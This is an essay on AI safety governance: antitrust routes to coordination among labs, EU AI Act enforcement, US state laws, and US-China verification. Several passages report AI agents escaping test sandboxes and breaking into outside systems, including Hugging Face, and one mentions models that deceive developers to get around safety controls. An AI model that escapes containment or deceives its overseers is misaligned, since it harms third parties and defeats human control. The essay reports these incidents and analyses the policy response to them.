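| Remedy | What it would do | Who could still sue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance or a review letter | An agency states whether it would challenge a particular plan | Customers, US states and authorities abroad | It cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful |
| Statutory exemption | Congress allows a defined kind of agreement | Authorities abroad, and anyone harmed by conduct outside the exemption | Companies may slow down but don't have to |
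| Government mandate | A law requires each company to test, wait or stop | Nobody over the delay itself, if the companies make no side deal | It needs legislation and an agency that can check compliance |

Guidance from antitrust agencies is the quickest remedy. A group of companies can describe its plan to the US Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", in which the department states whether it intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Most of the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One stressed that replies should be prompt, and another doubted that today's agencies would perform well.

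Companies lack clear written advice. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In a passage quoted by the legal affairs site Lawfare, Anthropic said that "clarity on antitrust regulation" would help determine whether and how laboratories can work together on safety standards. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

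The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 is one such route. It guarantees joint research projects the more lenient rule of reason, and if the companies notify the government, it limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, explains that the case for lenient treatment is strongest before a product reaches the market and when partners add no unnecessary limits on later competition. Three laboratories could use the law to study how agents escape from tests. It would help much less with a promise to stop research, because it protects companies that do research together.

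Britain's informal guidance on environmental agreements is a useful model. Since 2023, companies have been able to show a planned agreement to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which does not expect to fine them if they were open with it and it raised no concerns. The CMA could offer AI developers the same arrangement for safety tests.

Guidance is unlikely to be enough for an agreement not to train, which is why some companies want an exemption. Congress has granted exemptions before, for example to farm cooperatives and insurers. But a US exemption would not bind the European Commission or the CMA, so companies that sell worldwide would need permission in several places. Every company would also remain free to leave the agreement. Unless Congress attached conditions, an exemption would not specify who must slow down, by when, who checks compliance, or what happens after a breach.

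A mandate solves the legal problem more cleanly. If a law requires each frontier developer to wait 90 days, the companies don't need an agreement that could be challenged under competition law. The law also binds companies that would have refused to sign one. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this route, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives. Most of Amodei's November plan also relies on mandates, which makes it easier to defend under antitrust law than the industry-wide coordination he proposed in September. Critics can still object that large companies helped write the rules, but that is an objection about regulatory capture rather than a claim that the companies formed a cartel.

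The drawback is that a law takes time. Congress has to pass it, and an administration that prefers self-policing has to enforce it. If a dangerous model is a few months away, a narrow antitrust exemption could be worth having as a stopgap.

### Keeping a safety agreement from becoming a cartel

Critics of the exemption think the companies would use it for more than safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse", though they also proposed a structure for safety talks. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, said that self-regulation by big tech had been "a proven failure" and called on Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Twenty-six state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass AI safety rules without shielding the leading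 companies from competition, as Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*. Their view matters because states can bring antitrust cases themselves.

It is reasonable to worry that safety talks between rivals could lead to collusion, even if every executive is sincere. People who meet each month to discuss release dates for safety reasons will also learn when they can safely raise prices. They might also agree to limit their costly competition for computing power and describe the savings as a safety measure.

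An older American law shows how a government can limit this risk. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that keep to the terms get a defence against antitrust claims. The government sponsors the agreement, an official attends the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less restrictive would work. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Lawyers could dispute whether slowing AI counts as national defence, but Congress could copy the safeguards into a new law.

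The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each AI laboratory could do much of the checking that would otherwise require companies to see one another's plans. If laboratories had to stay below a training limit, each could show its records to the evaluators, who would tell the others only whether it had complied. The evaluators would need the same independence from the companies that auditors need.

An end date matters too. In 1994 Congress allowed American universities to agree on how to calculate financial aid if they admitted students without regard to their finances. Students later sued a group of leading universities, alleging that some of them did consider applicants' finances and that the agreement had reduced aid. Ten of the universities agreed to pay a total of $284 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The exemption had an expiry date, and in 2022 Congress let it lapse. An exemption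 for AI companies could expire after six months unless they showed what safety work they had done in that time.

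## Can other countries bind the large companies without Washington and Beijing?

If a government requires a delay by law, AI companies avoid the antitrust risk of agreeing on one privately. The American government could do this most easily, because most frontier developers are based in the United States, but it prefers voluntary agreements. Other governments can decide what companies may sell in their own markets, and many supporters of regulation think this gives them enough power over even the largest companies.

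Italy had some success in binding a large company in 2023. Its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way to refuse the use of personal data in training.

The value of its market limits what a government can demand. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might make a fifth of its sales in the EU at a 30% profit margin, earning $1.2 billion a year there. It would accept a testing rule that cost $50 million rather than leave. But if a rule delayed its models worldwide at a cost of $2 billion a year, leaving would be cheaper. If countries with another 30% of its sales adopted the same rule, leaving would cost $3 billion a year and the company would probably comply. The governments behind the September Call for Control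 would have more power if they all passed the same law.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules of this kind. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They must report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

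These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A withdrawal could cost a company that runs its model on its own servers far more than a fine. A recall would have much less effect on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

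A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

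Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show in some other way that it complies. The code is more specific than the Act, with a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, for instance, so it is easier to check whether signatories follow it. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

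### The first test

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Companies with the most advanced models got extra questions about systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes how the Office moved from a cooperative approach to expecting companies to have their paperwork ready.

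OpenAI and Anthropic then became the first real test of the Act, because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

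In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

The legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers cited by Constantin think it doesn't, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

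Both readings are plausible. The exemption lets researchers experiment without a regulator's approval, and the companies can say they were doing that. But a test that breaks into somebody else's computers has effects well beyond research. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", although lawmakers probably meant planned trials rather than escapes. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strongest AI law doesn't cover the stage of development at which the best-known accidents of 2026 happened.

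The European Commission may have an easier case if either company gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its questions. *Article 101*, the rule on fines, allows it to fine a provider for that or for refusing access to a model. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

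The AI Office is small for this work. It has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. Even if they all joined those two teams, the teams would have 110 people in total. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research organisation, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Sixty independent experts advise the office, and it has tools for whistleblowers and business customers to report suspected violations.

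### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe's convention on AI could in principle extend binding rules well beyond the EU, but it had not entered into force by early December 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories in late October. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) recorded no further ratification of the AI convention in November.

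The EU counts towards the five ratifications the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members. After the fifth ratification, there is a three-month wait, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month, according to Irish Tech News. If four more signatories had ratified on 10 December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel have all signed, but China hasn't. The American signature dates from the Biden administration.

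The convention would also reach private companies less directly than governments. Its main duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must "address" the risks but can choose how. The EU has declared it will do this through the AI Act, which already binds those companies. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The convention sets no fines. Its main contribution would be to require governments without a law like the AI Act to address the risks from private companies.

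### South Korea's light penalties

South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users. Companies must tell users when a product or service uses generative AI, and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative whom the science ministry can hold responsible.

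The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any for at least the first year. A large company could treat such a fine as a minor expense, though it might still comply to protect its reputation or its chances of winning government contracts. The ministry can also order a company to correct a violation, but the fine for ignoring that order has the same maximum.

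### Why American states acted

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. State legislators acted partly because Congress had not, and because they could pass a law without the 60 votes most bills need in the US Senate.

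California's first attempt failed in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures before training and exposed developers to lawsuits. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice and signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

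The rule on internal use shows an advantage California has over foreign governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there, so they cannot avoid the law by keeping a product off the Californian market. The EU's power depends mainly on what companies sell in Europe, and the AI Act largely leaves out models that a developer uses only internally.

California defines an incident narrowly, though. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, but the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around safety controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's duty to report the attack may therefore have depended on how its agents escaped.

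New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's model. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. The state had opened registration by November 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers.

Illinois went further on outside checks. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state. The audits could also help buyers and regulators elsewhere, because the same developers' models are used there.

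The table puts five of these laws and treaties to the same five questions.

| Rule | Who is bound | To do what | By when | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Providers that put them on the EU market | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Since August 2025; older models by August 2027 | AI Office | Fine, corrective order or withdrawal |
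| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law; address private companies' risks | Not yet in force | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties | No fine in the treaty |
| South Korea's AI law | Korean companies and foreign ones that affect Korean users | Label generative AI; manage the risks of high-impact and very large models | Since January 2026; no fines for at least a year | Science ministry | Corrective order; fine of up to 30 million won |
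| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers, with some duties for smaller ones | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Since January 2026; 15 days for most incidents | Emergency services office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework; report incidents | From January 2027; 72 hours for incidents | An office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

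These answers are much fuller than those in any summit declaration. California also sets a shorter time limit for emergencies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

### What threatens the state laws

Congress could override state laws with a federal one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to one. Supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill.

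Trump took another route in December 2025, with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened some states' access to federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost money can make legislators more cautious.

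Companies could also argue that forcing them to publish their views on risk violates their right to free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law on those grounds. The law required social media companies to report how they moderated certain content. California can reply that a safety framework is closer to a factual statement about a product. A court might accept that argument more readily for test results than for a company's opinion of catastrophic risk.

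The administration's main argument against state laws is that complying with 50 different rulebooks would be expensive, especially for small companies. The worry is reasonable, but the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly exempt small companies and overlap a good deal. Congress could solve the problem without weakening safety by putting the strictest of their duties into a federal law. If it only cancelled the state laws, most frontier developers would have no binding American safety framework.

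### Comparing the penalties

The laws look similar but set very different maximum fines. The EU maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The next table applies each maximum to a company with revenue of $20 billion.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 0.015% |
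| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| California, each violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| South Korea | About $20,000 | 0.0001% |

The company earns $600 million in about 11 days and $1 million in about 26 minutes. Delaying a valuable model could easily cost it more than New York's fine, so the fine alone gives it little reason to wait. Fines for several violations would add up, though, and the company might fear public embarrassment more than the fines.

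The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission may fine companies far less. Its July 2026 fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act was 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover. At that rate, a company with $20 billion in turnover would pay $26 million, which is still 26 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

The €15 million figure is the higher of the two for any company with less than €500 million in turnover. A developer with €50 million in annual turnover could therefore in theory be fined 30% of it, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. This is closer than anything in the state laws to the unequal burden on small companies that critics of AI regulation describe.

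### Which European rules spread abroad

Companies sometimes follow European rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple moved its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide. But when the EU made Apple allow rival app stores on the iPhone, Apple allowed them only in Europe, because companies can easily vary software by region.

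The EU's duties to assess AI models have a better chance of spreading beyond Europe than its rules on what users see. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe has also tested the model that Kenyans and Canadians use. But since August 2026 the EU has also required a label telling users they are talking to a machine, and a company can easily show that label only to Europeans.

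Foreign governments can also copy European law, and some have borrowed its focus on risk. South Korea's rules for high-impact systems resemble the EU's high-risk category, and Vietnam passed a risk-based AI law in December 2025. Japan's 2025 law, by contrast, promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate with the government but has no fines. Canada's bill on high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended.

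Critics of European regulation warn that companies will withhold products instead of changing them. They have some evidence.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | About four months |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | About five months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under three months |

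The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't yet apply when these products came out. Bard was late after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information, and Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act. All three products arrived within half a year, so the companies evidently thought the European market was worth the trouble. The delays still hurt users, and a start-up that had to wait five months for a tool might fall behind an American competitor.

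Meta withheld some models more permanently. Its licences for several open-weight models that handle images bar people and companies based in the EU from using them directly. This affects developers more than the late release of a chatbot does, because it can prevent them from building their own products. It also weakens Europe's alternative to closed American models.

### Tariffs and the European rulebook

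The United States also uses access to its market as leverage. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The Commission briefly held back a fine on Google's advertising business, then imposed one of €2.95 billion on 5 September. Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. In November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. In December, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the US trade office named European companies that could face restrictions, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral.

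The threats continued in 2026. Soares reports that after the Commission announced €890 million in fines on Google under the Digital Markets Act, apparently including the search fine, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". A few days later, the AI Office took up its enforcement powers on schedule. It sent its first requests in August and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn.

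So the threats did not stop the EU from acting. They may still have affected the size of fines or the Commission's choice of cases, but outsiders cannot easily observe such effects. The EU also depends on American chips and cloud services, and it joined the American-led Pax Silica supply-chain initiative in June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues note. A serious threat to chip supplies would be harder to resist than a tariff, because Europe could not quickly replace the chips.

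### Retreat or repair

The strongest evidence that Europe gave way is the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, during the trade dispute. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the law's publication date as 24 July 2026, nine days before the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply.

The Omnibus postponed those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The Commission can also limit the AI Act's requirements where a sector-specific law already has similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

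Supporters describe this as a repair. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to prove compliance, but the European standards bodies were running late. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that businesses were concerned about the August deadline because they lacked standards and guidelines. A hospital supplier might have paid for tests in 2026 and again when the standards arrived. Many of the companies that asked for more time were European.

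The content of the Omnibus mostly supports this reading. It did not reduce the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which are the powers that matter most to OpenAI, Google and Meta. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it even expanded the office's enforcement role. A government mainly trying to please Washington would probably have weakened the rules for frontier models first. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, from 2 December 2026.

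Because of the delay, though, a job applicant whom faulty software rejects in 2027 will not have the protection lawmakers promised, and companies that prepared on time spent money their competitors could save. The delay also gives companies a reason to wait and lobby before the next deadline. If the standards are ready and the EU postpones the rules again in 2027, it will be much harder to argue that postponement is a repair.

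### What the first cases could settle

Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". After four months, the Commission had asked questions but had not opened a formal case under its new powers.

A case against OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents would test whether the Act covers accidents inside a laboratory. If the Court of Justice ruled that it does, the Commission could demand changes to how an American company contains its models during testing, which would protect people in every country those models might reach. Otherwise, lawmakers would have to amend the Act to cover such accidents. The case could take years, so any changes the companies made in the meantime would also be useful evidence.

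The Commission could also end a case by accepting binding commitments from a company instead of fining it. These commitments might do more for safety than a large fine if they required better containment and regular outside inspections. Accepting only a promise to write another policy document would suggest that the AI Office lacked the staff or confidence to ask for more.

A case against Meta would test whether companies can refuse the code of practice and still meet the same standard. A case against a Chinese open-weight developer would show whether the Act can bind a company with little business in Europe. If the Commission ordered any developer to fix a dangerous model, regulators elsewhere could check whether the company had fixed it for their citizens too or only for Europeans.

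## Will the United States and China accept limits that each can check?

Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento can change how American companies behave, but they have little power over what a Chinese laboratory trains in China. One of the main American arguments against slowing down is that the United States would fall behind China. A lasting limit on frontier AI would therefore probably need both governments to agree. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but by early December they had announced no limit on development that either could check.

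### Three meetings and two sets of accounts

When Trump visited Beijing in May, the United States and China had held no official talks on AI for two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The leaders agreed to resume talks. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke about the agreement first, and China's foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials held the first session in September as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

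Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before their talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the same summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two countries still agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel appears in the White House's account and in the official list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which also includes a promise of another round of the AI dialogue in November.

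The two accounts use different terms for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter in a binding text, because most people take superintelligence to mean AI far beyond human ability. A government could argue that a rule on "super intelligence" did not cover a weaker model that helped someone make a pathogen.

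The two sides' accounts differed more after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the guardrails nor the agreement. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", but it doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions either.

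*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent describing the military agreement in two ways. He said that humans must be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would prevent a drone from choosing a target alone, but the second would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

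Xi may have agreed to this at the meeting, or Bessent may have read a military promise into Xi's general remark about human control. Xi and President Biden reached a clearer agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. The 2026 statement covers much more, but so far the only account of it is American.

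The next table puts these results to the five questions. The last row is an American rule from the same week.

| Result | Who is bound | To do what | By when | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, May | Both governments | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Next round in November 2026 | — | — |
| Incident channel, September | Both governments | Set up a way to report AI incidents | — | — | — |
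| "Minimum guardrails", November (American account only) | Both governments | Undefined | — | — | — |
| Humans in military decisions, November (American account only) | Both governments | Involve a human, at least in major operations | — | — | — |
| US chip rule, November | Companies subject to US export controls | Get a licence for advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Since 19 November 2026 | US Commerce Department | Fines or prison |

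The only complete row is for a rule that one country imposed to hold the other back.

The incident channel is the most practical of the joint results, but the governments have published few details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they have not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese electricity network, officials would need to know whom to call, how serious an incident had to be to justify a call, and whether they had to identify the model. The other government must also be willing to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

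Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful, but neither of Xinhua's reports on Shenzhen mentions it.

### The chip rule and the two-year lead

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power abroad that ran on chips they could not import. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

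*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that some American policymakers want to extend their country's AI lead over China to as much as two years before they negotiate. It cites some estimates that American laboratories are now six to 12 months ahead. These policymakers think tighter chip controls could persuade China to accept a deal soon rather than a more lopsided one later. Mahmood does not name them, so this may not be the administration's policy.

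If the controls slowed Chinese developers to half the American pace, the American lead would grow by six months a year. A 12-month lead would take two years to reach 24 months, and a six-month lead would take three. Both countries would keep building more capable models in the meantime, which a safety agreement would be meant to prevent.

China is also unlikely to see such a deal as fair. In its May *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House accepted "fairness and reciprocity" as the basis of the relationship. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said that fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators already doubted American motives, believing Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining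 the upper hand.

The chip rule could also make a later agreement harder to check. When a Chinese laboratory rents Nvidia chips abroad, the data centre has records that an American regulator may be able to obtain. If the laboratory moves to Chinese chips at home, the regulator loses access to such records. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could still buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind.

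### Why two cautious governments might still race

Two governments can both prefer a joint slowdown and still fail to agree on one. In this invented example, each fears losing control of its own AI, so slowing down together is the best result for both. The numbers are the values one country places on each result.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 4 | 0 |
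| This country races | 3 | 2 |

The worst result for either government is to hold back alone. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 2 on average (half of 4 plus half of 0) and racing is worth 2.5 (half of 3 plus half of 2), so it races. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance is above two-thirds.

If the two countries can check each other, each needs less trust in the other to hold back. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching cheating early enough for the other country to restart its own programme. A country that held back while the other cheated would then get 2 instead of 0 in four cases out of five, or 1.6 on average. At 50% trust, holding back is now worth 2.8, which is more than racing. The trust needed to make holding back the better choice falls from 67% to 29%.

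Some officials may think that winning the race alone would be better than a joint slowdown. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a government would be tempted to cheat even if it were sure the other would comply. With the same inspections, though, cheating would succeed only one time in five and otherwise lead back to the race, for an average of 2.6, compared with 4 for keeping the agreement. The other country would punish cheating by resuming the race, so no international court or IAEA-style agency would have to.

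This works only if detection comes early. A country that discovered a secret programme after a year might never catch up, and the faster AI advances, the less time inspectors have. False alarms are also a problem. If inspectors had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach each month, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false report in a year. The two countries would need a way to discuss suspicious findings before either withdrew. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission for this purpose in 1972.

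### How one country could check another

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Using several makes cheating harder, because a cheat would have to defeat them all. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or still need serious testing.

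Counting chips is the simplest place to start. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, so each government could declare how many it has and where they are, and inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records. The market concentration that worries competition authorities helps here, because one dominant supplier is easier to audit than 20. Smuggled chips and chips from a country's own factories are harder to count.

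Satellites can help find large data centres because these need power lines, cooling equipment and a lot of construction. Satellites cannot show what the chips inside are doing, so inspectors would have to visit the sites or leave monitoring equipment there.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. The developer would also keep a log of its training, and inspectors could later test whether the chips' records matched the log. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If a forbidden project used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the project's chips. This assumes that inspectors can sample from all the country's chips, which they could not do if some were at an undeclared site.

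Companies and governments would worry about inspectors stealing their secrets. Arms control offers a partial answer. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors spent years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory checking what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither group could move freely around the site it monitored. For AI, inspectors might run their tests on a sealed computer inside the data centre and take away only the result.

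Staff could report violations that the machines don't detect. Frontier training involves many engineers, and some would probably know about a secret run. They would need a safe way to contact the inspectors and protection for their families, which would be especially hard to guarantee in China. A witness can be valuable but may come forward years too late. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons and provided for no routine inspections. A Soviet scientist who defected in 1989, 17 years after the treaty, exposed much of it.

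### Counting the chips for one training run

South Korea and California both use 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) as a threshold for very large models. An inspector can estimate how many chips a training run of that size needs. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and developers get 40% of that in practice, one chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹, so finishing the run in that time would take about 32,000 chips.

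That many chips are hard to hide because, with their servers and cooling, they would use roughly 45 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 35,000 American homes. Small gaps in the count would also matter less. If sales records showed 100,000 chips and inspectors found only 97,000, the missing 3,000 would take more than two and a half years to complete the same run.

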